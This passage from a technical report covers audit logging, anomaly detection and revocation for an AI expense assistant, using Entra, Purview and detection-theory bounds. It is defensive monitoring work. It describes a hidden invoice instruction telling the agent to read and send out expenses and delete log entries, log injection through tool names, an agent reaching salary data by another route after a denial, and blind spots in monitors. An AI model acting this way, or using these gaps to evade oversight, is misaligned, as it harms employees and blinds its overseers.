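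For the same reason, the agent must not be able to write to its own audit log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted because the auditor is examining its behavior. Suppose the white text in the hotel invoice also contains an instruction to delete the past hour's log entries. An assistant with write access might follow it, using valid credentials. The log store should accept entries only from the gateway and the servers, and the assistant's token should include no permission for the store. The assistant's software can still send its own account of events, which is useful for finding faults, but the operator should store it separately and label it as self-reported.

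An agent without write access to a log can still influence it, because some of the logged values come from the agent's requests. In Solace's platform, these values include tool and agent names. In a plain-text log, a tool name containing a line break could create a fake entry that looks genuine. Solace recommends the JSON format, which converts such characters into harmless codes.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't stop a dishonest service from refusing to record what happened at its end, or the operators of all the systems involved from colluding. They also acknowledge that it doesn't align the model behind the agent, that is, make it pursue the aims people intend.

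### Prompts and personal data

Access records can't show that the assistant misread a receipt, so an investigator also needs the prompts, tool arguments and results. Kuehlewind and Birkholz give the example of an assistant that books an unexpected restaurant, where ordinary logs explain little about how it chose. In the more serious case of the hotel invoice, the hidden instruction exists only in the file and the agent trace. If the company had kept neither, it could establish that the assistant read 140 expenses but not why.

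The company has to keep traces of everyone's ordinary work, because the part of a trace that explains an alert comes before the alert. These traces are sensitive. Receipts can reveal where an employee slept, which clinic she visited and who ate dinner with her. Prompts may contain business secrets or material that a contract requires the company to protect. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that copying such content to a transparency log could expose it to more people than took part in the conversation.

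Correlation identifiers also create a privacy risk. When the same identifier follows a task through five services, those services can link the user's activity by comparing logs. An outside company that receives the identifier can also infer roughly how large the task was and who took part earlier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier where the services don't need to match records. A company could also replace the chain of names with an opaque code at its boundary and keep the key inside.

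They also want the content stored separately, with only its hash in the audit record. An investigator with permission can retrieve the content and use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it. Plain hashes protect short values poorly, though. There are fewer than a million possible amounts between €0.01 and €9,999.99, so a computer can hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. The logging system should add a secret random value to the content before hashing it.

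For the expense assistant, the company could keep access records for a year and encrypted traces for perhaps 60 days, long enough for employees to notice an error on a monthly statement. If a fault surfaced after the traces were deleted, the company could still use the access records to identify the client, session and user involved, but it probably couldn't determine the cause.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

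The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in hiring and credit scoring. An assistant that only files expenses probably isn't high-risk, but one that also evaluates employees' conduct might be.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention client identifiers or prompts, so the provider has to decide which fields serve the stated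 purposes.

Organizations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that this duty covers automatically generated logs under the organization's control, and that other EU or national law may set a different period. Article 19 places a similar duty on providers. Default storage periods can be much shorter. Auth0's *Log Data Retention* lists one day for the cheapest plan and 30 days for the most expensive, so a customer that needs to keep these logs for six months has to export them.

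None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

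## What can be inferred from access records in principle

Keeping logs for six months helps an investigator only if faulty runs leave different entries from sound ones. The usual way to look for differences, which predates AI agents, is to compare each user's activity with their past activity. This method only partly carries over to agents. However good the comparison is, the log may lack the information needed to tell a faulty run from a sound one, and faults may be so rare that false alerts far outnumber true ones.

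### Authorized users who misuse their access

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) was written for a customer whose audit trails came from accounting records. It assumed that an analyst could use such records to describe a person's normal use of a computer and then look for departures from it. It distinguished three kinds of internal user, from easiest to hardest to detect: a *masquerader*, who uses someone else's name and password; a *legitimate user*, who misuses their own access; and a *clandestine user*, who has enough control of the machine to keep their actions out of the log.

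A masquerader's activity is added to the account owner's, so it should show up as work at odd hours, higher volume or unfamiliar files. Misuse by a legitimate user may not look unusual. James P. Anderson Co. expected to catch such a user if they copied very large amounts of data, but thought no statistical method would catch small misuse, such as printing Snoopy calendars or reading two extra records. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, reasoned that no combination of technologies can stop legitimate users from abusing their authority, which makes auditing the last line of defense.

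An agent with a valid token is in the same position as a legitimate user. If hidden text in a hotel invoice makes the expense assistant read 140 old expenses, the volume may reveal the misuse, but charging one hotel bill to the wrong cost center is misuse as small as the two extra records. A faulty run also tends to replace a sound run rather than add to it. The assistant would have filed that hotel bill anyway, so the log contains none of the extra activity that reveals a masquerader.

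### Profiles and an agent's habits

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned the comparison with past behavior into a general scheme that doesn't depend on the type of computer or attack. The system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares every new audit record with the matching profile, updates the profile and reports anomalies. James P. Anderson Co. had already built a simple prototype. Once a day it assembled each user's records into sessions and grouped the sessions that used the same programs and files. It then reported any session in which a measure, such as connection time, lay more than 2.58 standard deviations from the group's average. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of values from their average.)

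This works for subjects with regular habits. An agent is probably more regular than a person in one respect, because it has a fixed set of tools and one set of instructions. A call from the expense assistant to the payroll system would stand out at once.

The expense assistant's working hours are less useful. James P. Anderson Co. counted five users' logons per hour on two days and summed the squared differences. The scores ran from 0 to 107, and only the two most irregular users would have come up for review. According to the same report, the test fails for anyone whose normal use covers every hour of the day. The assistant may well be such a user if it serves employees in several time zones and deletes abandoned drafts at night. An operator can recover some of the test's value by comparing the times of the assistant's calls for employee 217 with her working hours.

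A new model or a new set of instructions can also change the behavior of all 400 employees' sessions on the same day. The operator can keep the old profile and receive alerts about everyone, or let the profile adapt and risk treating a new fault as normal. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), warned that an attacker could train a self-learning detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. An agent that has misfiled expenses since its first day has the same effect without an attacker.

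Every agent session starts with no history of its own, like the new users for whom the 1980 prototype skipped its statistical test. The baseline for a session therefore has to come from earlier sessions of the same client, preferably ones with similar tasks.

Even a good baseline shows only that something is unusual. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested programs that AI agents had written, which then ran without a model choosing each step. It changed the programs' environment and tracked them with a monitor built from records of normal runs. In three of five task domains, the monitor caught most failures but also raised alarms in 52 to 69 percent of the cases where the program kept working despite the change. These programs aren't live agents, but an operator who often updates an agent should expect the same difficulty.

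### When sound and faulty runs leave the same log

When a faulty run leaves the same log as a sound one, as with the misread hotel receipt, any test that uses only the log must give the same answer for both. This holds whether the test is a simple threshold, a statistical model or a language model.

More often, a given log could come from either kind of run but comes more frequently from one of them. Suppose the expense assistant's sessions leave three kinds of log, with these invented frequencies:

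| Session log | Sound sessions | Faulty sessions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filing, no errors | 94% | 60% | −34 |
| A lookup that returned "not found" | 4% | 15% | +11 |
| Two filings within a minute | 2% | 25% | +23 |

The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the sum of the positive differences, here 34 points or 0.34. It is 0 when sound and faulty sessions leave the same logs equally often, and 1 when they never leave the same log. It limits every detector that sees nothing but the log:

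true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The true-positive rate is the share of faulty sessions that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other sessions that it flags. Each kind of log makes up some share of the faulty sessions and some share of the others. The gap between the detector's two rates is the sum, over the kinds it flags, of the first share minus the second. The gap is therefore largest when the detector flags exactly the kinds that make up a larger share of the faulty sessions than of the others.

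| The detector flags | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filings within a minute | 25% | 2% | 23 |
| Two filings or "not found" | 40% | 6% | 34 |
| Every session | 100% | 100% | 0 |

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated content, traces the bound to Le Cam's lemma, a result in statistics. Under the lemma, the false-positive rate and the share of missed faults must add up to at least 1 minus the distance. The best detector in the table has a false-positive rate of 6 percent and misses 60 percent of the faults, for a sum of exactly 0.66.

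The bound can overstate how well a detector can perform when an operator wants few false positives. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, it allows a true-positive rate of 36 percent, but the best detector in the example reaches only 25 percent.

Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen faulty session a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. No detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance, and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case that reaches this limit. For a distance of 0.34 the limit is 0.78, but the best possible AUROC for the sessions in the table is only about 0.67.

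Cao and colleagues point out that the bound covers everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records. A better algorithm can get closer to the bound, but raising it requires more data.

### Three faults and the data that would reveal them

Suppose employee 217 asks about an old claim and the assistant invents the expense number 99172. The expense system returns "not found". A single log entry can show this, but only if the server logs the result of the operation. The minimum fields that Kasselman and colleagues propose include the access decision, but that decision may well be "allowed" even though the lookup failed, because her approval covers reading expenses.

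An assistant that is working correctly can also get "not found" replies. The nightly clean-up may have deleted a draft that the assistant saw yesterday, or the employee may have mistyped the number. A list of deleted expenses would rule out the first explanation, but ruling out the second requires the employee's prompt. If 99172 is a real expense that she is allowed to read, the call succeeds and looks like any other lookup.

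A runaway loop can't be detected from a single log entry. If a session reads the same travel policy 300 times in ten minutes, each read looks ordinary, and the client's daily total rises only from 20,000 calls to 20,300, which is probably within its normal variation. If the log includes a session identifier, the operator can see that one session made six times as many calls as an employee usually generates in a day. A session that is working correctly might also make 300 calls to file the receipts from a long trip. The operator can tell the two apart by the resource field, which shows many different expenses for the working session and one document for the loop.

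The hardest case is a well-formed request with the wrong content. Suppose the company also lets the assistant pay suppliers. An invoice arrives from a printing firm, supplier 3107, and the assistant pays the right amount to supplier 3170, a furniture dealer the company often uses. The access record contains the client, the employee, the action "create", a payment number and "allowed", exactly as it would for a correct payment. The total variation distance between the distributions of records for correct and wrong payments is therefore zero. A detector that flags 5 percent of correct payments will also flag 5 percent of wrong ones, which is no better than picking payments at random.

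Logging the supplier's number hardly helps, since payments to 3170 are normal. The operator must compare each payment with its invoice, or with a purchase order that names the supplier, because neither the payments nor the invoices look odd on their own. The supplier's name must also reach the comparison without passing through the assistant, because if the assistant misread the invoice and filled in both the name and the number, the two will agree.

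The €90 taxi ride that an employee talked the assistant into filing without a receipt is a similar case. Its access record is normal, but a field stating whether a receipt is attached would show that it is missing.

Such a comparison can help catch more failures, as it did in one domain that Cao and colleagues tested. The programs compiled a daily report and couldn't observe whether it was correct, and the monitor built from normal runs missed 61 percent of the failures. The researchers then told the coding agent Codex that only its programs' own checks would call it back for repairs. Its new programs compared the answers to independent calls and missed none of their 122 failures, although the uncertainty interval for the miss rate reaches 37 percent. Programs from three openly available models given the same instruction still missed at least 84 percent. All these programs could access the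 data that would reveal the failures, but most didn't make the right comparison.

### Rare faults and false alerts

A detector can perform well in tests and still produce mostly false alerts. Of the expense assistant's 20,000 daily calls, suppose 20 belong to faulty runs. A detector that scores each call catches 90 percent of them and flags 1 percent of the harmless calls. On an average day:

- 20 faulty calls × 90% = 18 true alerts
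- 19,980 harmless calls × 1% = about 200 false alerts
- precision = 18 ÷ 218, or about 8%

The 1980 prototype's threshold of 2.58 standard deviations gives a false-positive rate of roughly 1 percent for one measure, if the values are normally distributed. James P. Anderson Co. put that threshold in the "five percent range", which would mean about five times as many false alerts.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, using an imaginary office with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write a million audit records a day, of which two intrusions affect ten each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent are correct. People judging such a detector tend to overlook how rare intrusions are, an error known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

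The number of false alerts staff will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson assumed they would accept half of all alerts being false. He considered this generous, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that they would stop trusting an alarm well before that point. Nobody had yet run such experiments with computer security staff.

To reach 50 percent precision, the expense assistant's detector can raise at most 18 false alerts a day, the same as its number of true alerts. That requires a false-positive rate of 18 ÷ 19,980, or about 0.09 percent (one harmless call in 1,110). A higher detection rate would barely help, because even catching all 20 faulty calls would raise precision only from 8 to 9 percent if the detector still flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones.

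The bound means that a detector can catch 90 percent of faulty calls with 0.09 percent false positives only if the total variation distance between the logs of faulty and harmless calls is at least 0.899, which is a severe requirement. Lookups of expense numbers that never existed might come close to that distance if employees rarely mistype. A detector can't separate payments to the wrong supplier from correct payments this well unless it also has the invoice.

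The operator can sometimes remove many false alerts by finding their common cause. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that false positives deserve the same close analysis as true positives. Suppose 120 of the 200 daily false alerts come from drafts that the nightly clean-up deleted. If the detector has a list of deleted drafts, it can ignore those drafts, and precision rises to 18 percent.

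### Combining alerts by session or client

One reply to the base-rate argument is that nobody has to act on single calls. Axelsson acknowledged that using ten records as the unit of analysis was a simplification, and that different intrusions call for different units. For agents, the natural unit is often the session. Whether analyzing whole sessions helps depends on how the faulty calls are spread across them.

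Suppose each of the 400 employees has one session a day with 50 calls, and all 20 faulty calls occur in the same session because the assistant is stuck in a loop. The operator keeps the same detector but investigates only sessions with at least five flagged calls. The faulty session will have about 18 flagged calls. A sound session averages 0.5 and, if false alerts occur independently, about one in 7,000 sound sessions will reach five. The operator would therefore get one false alarm every two or three weeks, instead of 200 a day.

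If the 20 faulty calls are spread over 20 sessions, this rule misses nearly all of them. Investigating every session with at least one flagged call would catch about 19 of them, but it would also mean investigating about 150 of the 380 sound sessions. Precision would be 11 percent, hardly better than before.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because unusual but harmless activity comes in clusters. If an employee files two months of receipts in one evening, every call may trigger the detector, and the resulting 30 alerts are little better evidence of a fault than a single alert.

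*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a general result that if one observation separates two sources by a total variation distance of δ, then n independent observations separate them by at least 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.3, 50 calls guarantee a distance of 0.79 and 100 calls a distance of 0.98. The guarantee requires the fault to affect all of those calls. When δ is zero, the distance stays at zero for any number of independent observations, so a thousand payments to wrong suppliers are no easier to find than one if the log lacks the information that would reveal them.

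Combining alerts across a whole client can help reveal the faulty update that causes 40 duplicate filings a day. With the same detector, the client normally has about 200 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of about 14 from chance alone. The duplicates add roughly 36 alerts a day. On the first day, this puts the count 2.5 standard deviations above normal, which could still be chance, but over five days the total is 5.7 standard deviations above normal. Real workloads vary more than this calculation assumes, so the operator might need longer. The operator can infer from the excess that the assistant's behavior has changed, but not which of the roughly 236 daily alerts are duplicates.

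Waiting for more evidence also risks responding too late. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Such a policy works for duplicate expenses, which the company can still correct a week later, but much less well for the hidden instruction in the hotel invoice, because the assistant may need only a minute to read the 140 expenses and send them elsewhere.

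## Which anomalies to alert on

An alert rule specifies a pattern in the access records and the threshold at which someone must review it. Identity products already include some rules for agents, but most are meant to detect an attacker who has taken over the agent. An operator who also wants to detect hallucinations and faulty reasoning must add rules, choose a baseline for each, and decide in advance how to respond.

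### Detections already in products

Microsoft's Entra builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections for agents. The last column of this table adds hypothetical causes that involve no attacker.

| Detection | What Entra compares | Microsoft's interpretation | Possible cause without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The resources an agent targets with those it usually accesses | An attacker may be after sensitive resources outside the agent's purpose | The company connects the expense assistant to a new booking system |
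| Sign-in spike | The number of sign-ins with the agent's usual frequency | An attacker may be using automation or a toolkit | All 400 employees file before the year-end deadline |
| Failed access attempt | The agent's requests with its permissions | An attacker may be replaying the agent's token against a resource it isn't authorized to use | The model looks for travel allowances in the payroll system |
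| Sign-in by risky user | The risk rating of the user for whom the agent signs in | An attacker may be exploiting the agent with her stolen credentials | She signs in from a hotel abroad |
| Confirmed compromised | Nothing, because an administrator sets it by hand | The agent is compromised | The administrator misjudged an earlier alert |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | The agent's activity with known attack patterns | The activity fits one of those patterns | The assistant's cloud provider gives it a network address that an attacker once used |

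Only the detections for unfamiliar resources and sign-in spikes compare an agent with its own past behavior. None of Microsoft's descriptions mentions hallucination or a bad plan. If the model picks the payroll system by mistake, an analyst who follows the description will look for a stolen token, find none, and may close the alert even though the agent malfunctioned.

Entra also works with sign-ins and tokens, which are coarser than the calls in a resource server's log. A session can read the travel policy 1,000 times with one token, so a runaway loop may add no sign-ins. The hidden instruction in the hotel invoice makes the assistant read 140 old expenses, but all are in the expense system, which the assistant uses every day. Entra would probably not detect either fault.

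Microsoft classes all six detections as offline, meaning Entra computes them after the sign-in. According to Microsoft, offline results can take up to 48 hours to appear in the reports, and the expense assistant makes 40,000 calls in that time. *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, a running list of changes to the product's documentation, records no switch to real-time detection for agents, though it may miss a change.

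Microsoft's documentation gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for any of the six. Its guide *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* says that blocking risky agents leaves legitimate ones unaffected, but gives no measurements to support this. The guide recommends starting in report-only mode, in which Entra records what a policy would have blocked but lets the traffic through. A month in this mode would let the company count its false alerts, but not the faults it missed.

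Google Cloud offers log-based rules for AI services that flag a new API method, a new geographic location or activity from a dormant account. It labels each rule with an attack stage, such as "Initial Access" or "Persistence". Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* also describes detectors that run alongside the agent, including one for tools that hide data inside other files.

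Purview, Microsoft's data protection service, comes closer to monitoring what an agent does with its access. *MC1200579* announced a policy that Purview applies automatically to agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. The policy raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds. Answering a customer's question at a Microsoft (2026) event, a Microsoft employee said that Purview examines an agent's responses as well as its data access and sharing. This goes beyond access records, but it is meant to prevent leaks of sensitive data, so it is not designed to catch actions that leak no data, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

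### Signals of a failing agent

The following rules would cover more of the failures that matter to the company. Faults are rare, so the innocent explanation for each signal will often be the right one.

| Failure type | Signal | Innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Requests for records or tools that don't exist | An employee mistyped a number, or the nightly clean-up deleted the record | Search the list of deleted records, then read the employee's prompt |
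| Hallucination | Repeated malformed arguments, such as a date in the amount field | The service changed its format | Find out whether other clients began to get the same error |
| Faulty reasoning | A retry loop, with the same action on the same resource many times in one session | The service is slow and the networking code resends requests | Compare the request identifiers and the service's response times |
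| Faulty reasoning, jailbreak or prompt injection | A denied request followed by another route to the same data | The assistant's instructions name a fallback | Read the instructions, then establish what the assistant did with the data |
| Prompt injection | Reads unrelated to the task | The employee added a second task | Compare the reads with her request |
| Jailbreak or prompt injection | Bulk export | An auditor asked for a year of expenses | Ask the employee, and find out where the data went |
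| Prompt injection | A destination the client has never contacted | The company added a tool | Search the record of configuration changes |
| Fault in the shared model, instructions or tools | One unusual action for many users at once | A company-wide email asked everyone to do it | Compare the start time with the latest release |

Several of these rules need more data than the minimum access record contains. To find malformed arguments, the service has to log why a request failed. The operator can detect a new destination only if the assistant's outgoing traffic passes through a gateway that logs it. Identifying reads unrelated to the task requires some record of the task, which access records lack. Without one, the operator can still find suspicious reads by comparing sessions. If sessions that file one receipt normally read fewer than five old expenses, one that reads 140 is worth investigating.

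It is hard to write a rule that detects when an agent is denied data and then tries to get it another way. Suppose employee 217 asks her assistant what a colleague earns. The payroll system refuses the assistant's request, and two minutes later the assistant opens a budget spreadsheet that lists salaries. The document store allows this because she can read the folder. Refusals are common and the second read is permitted, so neither log entry is suspicious alone. A rule can match the pair only if somebody has recorded that both resources contain salaries. Kasselman and colleagues recommend correlating events across agents, tools and services to detect "unexpected action sequences", but their draft does not define which sequences count.

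The records often aren't enough to tell whether an attacker is behind the pattern. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says an outside attacker working through an agent may behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He advises looking at what happened before and after the access. In the salary example, the analyst would check whether the assistant had just read a document from outside the company and whether it sent the figures anywhere.

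Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, works through a first check on a staged case in which an agent emails an invoice to an outside executive on a user's behalf. The check joins three logs:

1. The mail system's entry names the agent, the user, the recipient and the subject line. It also contains a network address, but the address belongs to Microsoft, so it doesn't show where the request came from.
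2. The token and request identifiers in that entry lead to the matching entry in the Graph activity log, which contains the real address.
3. The token identifier also leads to the sign-in log, which gives the agent's display name, its template and the permissions in the token. Among these is the permission to send mail.

Entra does not label the sign-in as delegated, so Graeber inferred the delegation from one field that marks the client as an agent and another that marks the subject as a person. Together, the three entries show who sent the message, under whose authority and from where, but not whether the user asked for it.

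In another staged case from May 2026, when Entra's agent identities were still in preview, an agent added a password to another agent's template. The audit entry labeled the agent "notAgentic" and contained no identifier that matched the other logs. Graeber had to match the entries by time and agent, and cautions that such inference is always prone to error.

How an analyst closes an alert can affect later ones. In Entra, "confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "dismiss risk" clears the current alert but lets similar activity raise new ones. If the auditor's export triggers an alert, the analyst should choose "dismiss risk", because the next bulk export may not be an auditor's.

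Bulk exports and new destinations should trigger an immediate alert, since the company can't recall data that has left. Malformed arguments can be counted daily instead. Requiring two signals in the same session reduces false alerts further. If 1 percent of the 400 daily sessions contain a bulk read and 1 percent contact a new destination, each rule alone raises four alerts a day. If the two events are independent, both occur in the same harmless session about once in 25 days. They aren't fully independent, because the auditor's export would probably do both.

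### Pooled and per-user baselines

Suppose one session gets stuck and makes 1,000 extra calls, raising the client's total for the day from its average of 20,000 to 21,000. If the daily total has a standard deviation of 1,000 calls, it will be at least this high by chance on about one day in six. An alert on the client's total that is sensitive enough to catch the stuck session would also raise a false alarm about once a week.

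The same calls are obvious in the user's own record, where her daily count rises from 50 to 1,050. If an employee's daily count has a standard deviation of 15, that is 67 standard deviations above average.

Pooling hides the burst for two reasons. First, adding up many people's counts also adds up their variation. If the 400 employees' counts varied independently, the total would have a standard deviation of 15 × √400 = 300. The extra calls would then put the total 3.3 standard deviations above average, one-twentieth as many as in the user's own record. Second, in practice the counts also rise and fall together, for example at the end of the month, which raises the total's standard deviation from 300 to 1,000.

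Now suppose that after an update the assistant looks up home addresses in the staff directory, once for each of 300 employees. Each employee's count rises from 50 to 51, which no per-user baseline would flag, and the client's total rises to 20,300, which is also unremarkable. The operator finds the fault by grouping the records by client and action, then counting the different users in each group. If the assistant normally looks up an address for two employees a day, 300 in one day stands out.

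| What the operator counts | One session makes 1,000 extra calls | One odd call for each of 300 employees |
|---|---|---|
| All calls by the client | 21,000 (1 standard deviation above average) | 20,300 (0.3 above) |
| Calls for one affected employee | 1,050 (67 above) | 51 (0.07 above) |
| Employees for whom the client took the odd action | At most 1 | 300 instead of the usual 2 |

The rule should count users rather than calls, because a single looping session could otherwise look like a fault in the whole client. An operator therefore needs two baselines, one for each client-user pair and one for the number of users who share an action.

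Per-user baselines give 400 chances a day for a false alert. If counts followed a normal distribution, a limit of 3.7 standard deviations above average, or about 105 calls, would produce roughly one false alert a month. Real counts include days when an assistant makes 300 calls to file receipts from a user's long trip, so the limit has to be higher, but it can still be well below 1,050.

An employee who has used the assistant for only four days has too little history for a baseline. The operator can blend her average with everyone's, giving her own days more weight as they accumulate:

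expected calls = (n × her average + k × client average) ÷ (n + k)

n is the number of days she has used the assistant, and k is the number of days of her own history that should count as much as the client's average. If k is 10, the client average is 50 calls a day, and she has made 20 calls a day for four days, the expected count is (80 + 500) ÷ 14, or about 41. After 40 days at 20 calls a day, it falls to 26.

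Microsoft describes Entra's baseline as belonging to the agent rather than to each user it serves. If one agent identity serves all 400 employees, a burst of sign-ins for one of them is harder to pick out from everyone else's. With a separate agent identity for each of 12 departments, each baseline would cover about 33 people. One person's burst would then be easier to find, but a fault that affects three people in every department would be harder to notice unless the operator also groups the records by the template the identities share.

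### Why the version belongs in the key

An update can make a baseline outdated even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a new model checks the travel policy more carefully and makes 65 calls per employee instead of 50. The client's total rises to 26,000, six standard deviations above average, although the assistant may be working better than before. A new instruction to ask employees about unclear receipts could lower the total, because the assistant waits for answers instead of trying several lookups. If the company adds a currency converter, the assistant contacts a new destination for every employee who has been abroad, which triggers the new-destination rule each time.

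If the operator groups records by client, version and action, the old version's history stays intact and the new version starts its own. The version should cover the model, the instructions and the list of tools. The agent platform could compute one short fingerprint from all three, so any change produces a new value. Kasselman and colleagues allow the service that issues an agent's credentials to first examine the agent's software and configuration, and to use the result when deciding which attributes the credentials contain. A version obtained this way would be more reliable than one the agent's software reports itself.

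A new version has no history on its first day, so the company could give it to 20 employees and compare them with the other 380. Both groups face the same month-end rush, so it doesn't distort the comparison. At 65 calls each, the 20 employees generate 1,300 calls instead of the expected 1,000. If their call counts vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 67, so an increase of 300 is clear within a day. The operator can then check whether the extra calls are policy lookups, which the release would explain, or more filings per receipt, which it would not.

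A small trial is slow to reveal rare faults. The update that files one duplicate in every 500 calls would produce about two duplicates a day among the 20 employees, and an analyst might attribute these to chance for several days. The company could extend the trial or check directly for duplicates, which needs no baseline.

When records are split by version, a team that edits the assistant's instructions every day will never have more than a day of history for any version. The team can keep the version in each record but combine versions that behaved the same. Splitting by version also misses changes that the company doesn't control, such as a vendor replacing the model behind an unchanged name. The records will then show the same behavior shift for many users without a recorded release, and the operator should treat that as an alert too.

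### Narrowing, revoking and suspending

Once an alert looks genuine, the operator can narrow the agent's permissions, revoke one agent instance or suspend the whole client. Each step stops more activity than the one before it but also disrupts more legitimate work.

Narrowing permissions works when a fault affects only one kind of action. If the assistant files duplicates, the company can withdraw its permission to write expenses but not to read them, so employees can still ask about travel policy and old claims. This would not help with the hotel invoice, because the hidden instruction works with read permission alone. In that case, the company would restrict where the assistant can send data, or limit it to reading expenses from the current month.

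Revoking an instance suits a fault in one session, such as the loop with 1,000 extra calls. It requires a session identifier in the token, which is still a proposal, and a way to make each service enforce the revocation. A resource server usually checks a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so it may accept a token after it has been revoked. A session that reads the travel policy 30 times a minute could then make another 900 calls if its token has 30 minutes left.

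*Shared security signals* close this gap. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets services subscribe to one another's security events, and two companion specifications define the kinds of event, such as a revoked session, a disabled user or a change in risk level. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a service that receives such a signal should reduce access, for example by ending local sessions, discarding stored tokens or evaluating its policies again. It must not go on using tokens or stored decisions that the signal has made invalid. For employee 217's looping session, sess-58c1, the exchange could go like this:

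1. The gateway counts 200 identical reads in the session and alerts the security team.
2. An analyst confirms from the request identifiers that the model is repeating the reads, and revokes the session.
3. The authorization server stops issuing tokens to sess-58c1 and sends a "session revoked" event to its subscribers.
4. The expense system discards what it has stored about the session and refuses the next call.
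5. Both systems log the revocation and its cause.

This works only if every service in the chain subscribes. An outside supplier's system that doesn't subscribe will keep accepting the token until it expires.

Suspending the client stops all 400 employees' sessions at once. If each employee then loses 15 minutes to manual filing, a one-day suspension adds 100 hours of work. Correcting 40 duplicates at ten minutes each takes less than seven hours, so returning to the previous version is a better response to that fault than suspension. But if the assistant is sending expense histories to a stranger, the company should suspend the client first and look for the affected session afterwards.

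The damage can extend beyond the company, because an Entra template can serve agents in several organizations' directories. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, another running list of documentation changes, notes that disabling a template globally can make related agents in the other organizations fail. According to the same list, an individual agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it, can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on. A company that lets sponsors act on alerts at night should therefore make sure an owner or administrator is available to reverse a mistake.

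Entra offers few steps between watching an agent and stopping it. An administrator can disable the agent or confirm that it is compromised, which sets its risk level to high and triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents. AdminDroid, a vendor of Microsoft 365 management software, also describes a button for revoking the agent's active sessions, but it ends all of them at once. For an agent that uses its own identity, Microsoft says blocking is the only control a risk policy can apply. An agent has no equivalent to the identity check or password change that a person can complete when their account looks risky.

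### How Entra treats delegated traffic

Entra applies access rules through Conditional Access, a system of policies that it evaluates whenever it issues or refreshes a token. Which policies apply depends on the subject of the token, as Microsoft sets out:

| How the agent gets access | Subject of the token | Policies that apply |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user | Those for users and groups |
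| With its own identity | The agent identity | Those for agent identities or their template |
| With its own user account | The agent's user account | Those for agents' user accounts |
| With an API key | None, because Entra issues no token | None |

In the on-behalf-of case, the user signs in to the agent, and the agent exchanges her token for a new one for each service it calls. Entra evaluates its policies at each exchange, but Microsoft specifies that they cover the user, not the agent identity. The change list for *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* also clarifies that selecting an agent identity in a policy does not cover this traffic.

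The standard response to a risky agent is to block it. Microsoft provides a managed policy that does this automatically for high-risk agent identities, and AdminDroid describes a ready-made template with the same purpose. If Entra rated the expense assistant as high-risk, then by Microsoft's rules such a policy would stop the nightly clean-up, which runs under the assistant's own identity, but not the 20,000 calls a day that the assistant makes on behalf of employees. Even where the policy applies, the block may come late, although AdminDroid advertises this kind of blocking as real-time. Entra can block a token only after it has rated the agent, and the offline detections may take two days.

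The company can control the delegated calls through policies on its users. Microsoft suggests, among other measures, requiring risky users to secure their accounts and asking for a second proof of identity when a sign-in looks suspicious. These measures help if somebody has stolen employee 217's password, but if the assistant itself is at fault, her account isn't risky and the policies will let the calls through. Blocking her access to the expense system would stop the assistant from filing expenses for her, but it would probably also stop her from filing them by hand.

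An administrator can stop the agent for everyone by disabling it, which according to Microsoft prevents all of its sign-ins across Entra and connected applications. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also offers policy templates, including one that prevents users from signing in to agents. The operator should test its chosen method on a delegated session before an emergency and check the result in the log of non-interactive user sign-ins, where Entra records this traffic.

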